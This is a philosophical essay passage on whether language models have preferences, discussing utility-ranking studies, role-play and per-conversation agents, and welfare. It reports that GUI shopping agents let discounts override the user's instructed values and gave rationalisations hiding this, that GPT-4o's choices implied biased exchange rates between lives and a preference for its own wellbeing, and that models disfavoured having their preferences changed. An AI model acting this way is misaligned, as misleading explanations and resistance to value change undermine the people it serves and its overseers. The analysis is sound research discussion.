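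There is some evidence that the ranking exists inside the models. When a model read a description of a single outcome, Mazeika and colleagues could use its internal activity to estimate the utility they had inferred for that outcome from the model's choices. These estimates were more accurate for larger models. Like the starlings that responded faster to better options, the models seem to have information about an option's value before they compare it with others. But this doesn't show that the models use the information to choose. Researchers could test that by changing the activity, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban network.

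Some of the rankings were disturbing. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To get these exchange rates, they fitted a curve to each group, with the utility of N lives equal to a × ln N + b. The results depend heavily on a, which measures how quickly utility rises with the number of lives. Suppose one Japanese life has 1.15 more utility than one American life. If a is 0.5 for both groups, it takes e^(1.15 ÷ 0.5), or about ten, American lives to match one Japanese life. If a is 2, it takes fewer than two. A model can therefore have an extreme exchange rate without an extreme preference for one nationality, if its utility rises slowly with the number of lives.

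GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. On the behavioural standard, its choices count for more than its denial. On the reflective standard, the denial might express its values, and the exchange rates implied by its choices might reflect a bias it doesn't endorse, just as a person can sincerely believe in equality but still favour some people over others.

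One of the study's results resembles a second-order desire. The researchers added outcomes in which the model's preference between two things would later be reversed. Larger models ranked these outcomes lower when the reversal affected a strong preference, so their rankings included attitudes to their own rankings. Mazeika and colleagues note that this doesn't show that the models actively resist changes to their values. It also doesn't show that a model has examined a preference and decided to keep it.

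### Changes in wording, action and reasoning

These preferences stayed fairly stable when Mazeika and colleagues changed the questions. In OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities remained highly correlated when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long passages of computer code. Yet Khan and colleagues found in 2025 that such preferences can shift with wording or format. Both findings can be correct, because a ranking that runs from an asteroid strike to a gift of $500,000 can stay much the same overall even if a model's preference between kayaks and parrots changes with the wording. Stability in the ranking as a whole is therefore weak evidence that exchange rates between lives are stable, since those rates can depend on small differences.

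A forced choice can also create the preference it is supposed to measure. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. The customer could name a number and might then feel committed to it, but didn't want that number before the waiter asked. A model that has to answer "A" or "B" is in a similar position. If it would refuse to choose or call the options equally good without the forced choice, its answers may show a ranking that has no effect when nobody asks for one.

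Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a museum. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the painting that their earlier choices had ranked highest. That is far more than chance if there are many paintings, but the ranking still failed to predict many answers. The test also covered only what the models said they would do.

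AI agents that act on websites provide evidence about actual choices. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, gave four agents 14 tasks, such as buying groceries, booking a flight and renting a car, on copies of real websites. They either told the agent that the user had one of 12 values or preferences, or gave it no such description. On six of the tasks, some products were labelled as discounted, popular or bestselling.

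The agents usually acted on the values in their instructions. Those with a value to follow used more of the relevant search filters and chose products that suited it, while those without one took the shortest route and tended to favour cheap and popular products. But discounts and advertisements often overrode the instructed values. The agents then looked at fewer options and produced rationalisations that hid the conflict between the choice and the value. An observer who read only an agent's instructions and explanation could easily think it had prioritised sustainability when it had chosen based on the discount.

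The researchers gave the agents in this study their values, so the study doesn't show whether a model acts on preferences of its own. One possible sign of such preferences is effort, since someone who wants a result usually works harder for it. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that models did better work on four kinds of task when the instructions urged them to try as hard as they could. Their ordinary work was therefore not their best, and experimenters can use the difference to measure motivation. A model that really prefers one outcome to another should do better work when the preferred outcome depends on that work. However, calling the model a "world-class" essayist instead of a "skilled" one also made a significant difference, which suggests that some of the extra effort comes from playing the part of a better writer.

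The models in Mazeika and colleagues' main experiment ranked outcomes without writing down any reasoning first. This is evidence against the view that ranking requires deliberation, at least in something like Dewey's sense of step-by-step rehearsal. A defender of that view can reply that a model may compare futures internally before it writes its answer. Some looking ahead is possible, since one model had rhymes available before it wrote a line. But the orderly answers don't show that the models compared futures, because stored associations with each outcome could also produce them.

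A more direct test would be to have a model rank the same pairs of outcomes twice, once immediately and once after writing out what would follow from each outcome. If the ranking stayed the same, the reasoning would probably be applying or explaining an order that already existed. If repeated reasoning led to the same new ranking each time, it would be forming the ranking, as Dewey thought deliberation does. If the new ranking was different each time, the reasoning would only have made the model less consistent. The researchers would also need to check whether the reasoning affected the choice, because Gebreegziabher and colleagues' agents show that a model's stated reasons can conceal what influenced its choice.

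### Whose preferences they are

A model can represent a desire without having it. Anthropic gives the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story, a language model has to represent what Linda and David each want, but doing so doesn't make it want the job. Similarly, the values that Mazeika and colleagues found in their models' activity might belong to a character that the models represent, such as a helpful assistant.

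Dung and Thormann (2026) contrast explanations that attribute mental states to language models with explanations that treat their behaviour as role-play. A human actor who plays a miser has other preferences offstage, and we can discover them by watching how he spends his own money. If a model is always playing some character, there may be no offstage behaviour to observe. Calling its behaviour role-play then does not reveal any other preferences.

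The philosopher Simon Goldstein draws a different conclusion in a comment on the Substack pauldfr. He and Harvey Lederman defend the view that each conversation with a language model is a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Goldstein thinks much talk of role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. On this view, a model that plays a pirate in one conversation and a doctor in another does not have inconsistent desires, any more than two people with different tastes do.

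This would change what Mazeika and colleagues' results mean. They combined answers from many separate runs, so on Goldstein's view their utility function describes a population, as an opinion poll does. Circular preferences were rare, but that would then show mainly that the agents in different conversations agree. As the example of the three directors shows, people who each have consistent preferences can form a group with circular ones when they disagree. Asking about many outcomes within one conversation would be more informative, though the model could then see its earlier answers and try to be consistent with them.

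Goldstein and Lederman base their account on interpretationism, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that this view doesn't require a system to be conscious or to have any particular kind of internal state. They contrast interpretationism with the idea that language models are like photocopiers, which pass on what people have written without meaning anything by it.

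Other philosophers want evidence from inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both whether language models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) argues that current methods of looking inside models are too fragile to show that a model has states like desires, and that researchers should start from what models do. That is a fair criticism of any study that finds a pattern of activity and names it "utility". But behaviour alone isn't enough either, since it can't distinguish a model's values from its way of pursuing them. The best evidence would probably come from changing something inside a model and finding that its choices changed in the same way across many tasks.

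### Preferences made from reasons and values

Even an accurate list of an agent's preferences may leave out why the agent has them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They object to the common assumption among AI researchers that a utility function can represent what a person values. They also think some of a person's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. The person's preferences would then have gaps that a single utility function can't represent.

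The woman who chooses between coffee and tea likes the taste of coffee and wants to stay calm in meetings. These desires stay the same from day to day, while her preference between the drinks changes. She usually chooses coffee, so a machine that relied only on her past choices would bring her coffee before an interview, when she would prefer tea. With information about her reasons, it could choose correctly even if she had never had an interview before.

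A person might have to work out that coffee would make her nervous before she can prefer tea. If she already cares more about staying calm than about the taste of coffee, she needs this foresight only to apply that ranking to the drinks, so the example may not show that ranking itself requires reasoning.

The argument poses a greater challenge when a person has no such ranking. Sartre's young man has to choose between his mother and the Resistance, and his existing values may not determine which matters more. If he reaches a preference by thinking about what each choice would mean, his reasoning has helped produce the ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give good grounds for thinking that many human preferences are formed this way, but they don't show that all of them are. A thirsty person who reaches for water hardly seems to construct a preference from reasons.

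In experiments on language models, a model's choice between two policies might come from a stable concern for fairness or from frequent praise of one policy in its training data. The pattern of choices could be equally orderly in either case. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could change a relevant fact, for instance by telling the model that the policy it prefers harms the people it is meant to help. If the model's choice depends on concern for those people, the choice should change.

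### Prediction, welfare and responsibility

Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can often use the behavioural standard. A shopper who knows that an AI agent tends to pick discounted products can take precautions without deciding whether it wants anything. But a preference that fits an agent's past choices may not predict its choices in a new situation, just as the rule that the woman always prefers coffee fails before a meeting. Knowing what produces the choices makes it easier to tell when such predictions will fail, so the mechanistic standard is worth the extra work when mistakes could have serious consequences.

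The standard for attributing preferences matters more when the question is how well an agent's life is going. According to desire theories of welfare, things go well for someone to the extent that they get what they want. If a thermostat had desires simply because attributing them fit its behaviour, leaving it in a freezing room with a broken boiler would be bad for it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, which might have this result, from a supplemented version that also requires certain background conditions. Some AI systems may have desires even under the more cautious versions, because interpretationism in general doesn't depend on what a system is made of.

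One could object that only conscious beings have welfare. *AI Wellbeing* replies that people could know that visiting aliens had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether they were conscious. That is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether satisfying a desire matters to something that feels nothing. GPT-4o's high ranking of its own wellbeing doesn't settle this either, since a system can rank statements about its wellbeing without having any. The reflective standard is clearly too strict here, because a rat or a baby can suffer from thirst without being able to assess its values.

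If Goldstein and Lederman are right that each conversation is a separate agent, millions of agents could have their own desires at once, and most would last only as long as a conversation. Trying to satisfy "the model's" preferences by averaging across agents might then satisfy some and frustrate others.

Responsibility seems to require more than welfare does. People don't blame a rat for taking food from a kitchen, although it prefers food to hunger and knows where to find it. They blame an adult for doing the same partly because the adult could have considered whether to act on the desire. This fits the reflective standard, but blame doesn't require the person to have imagined two futures before acting, since someone who takes the food without thinking may be to blame for not having thought.

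A court can fine a company without deciding whether the company has a mind, and the fine may work as long as the company responds to costs. Blaming the company for having the wrong priorities makes more sense if it had some way of reviewing them. If an airline's board received reports of ice on the wings and never discussed them, it failed to use its ability to review the airline's priorities, an ability that a thermostat doesn't have.

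Attributing preferences to an AI agent may distract from the people who shaped them. If a shopping agent ignores a customer's request for sustainable goods and buys whatever is on sale, its choice may reflect its training, the customer's instructions and the design of the website. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards appropriate to their social roles, and that everyone affected should help decide those standards. By such standards, the shopping agent is a bad assistant whether or not it prefers discounted goods.
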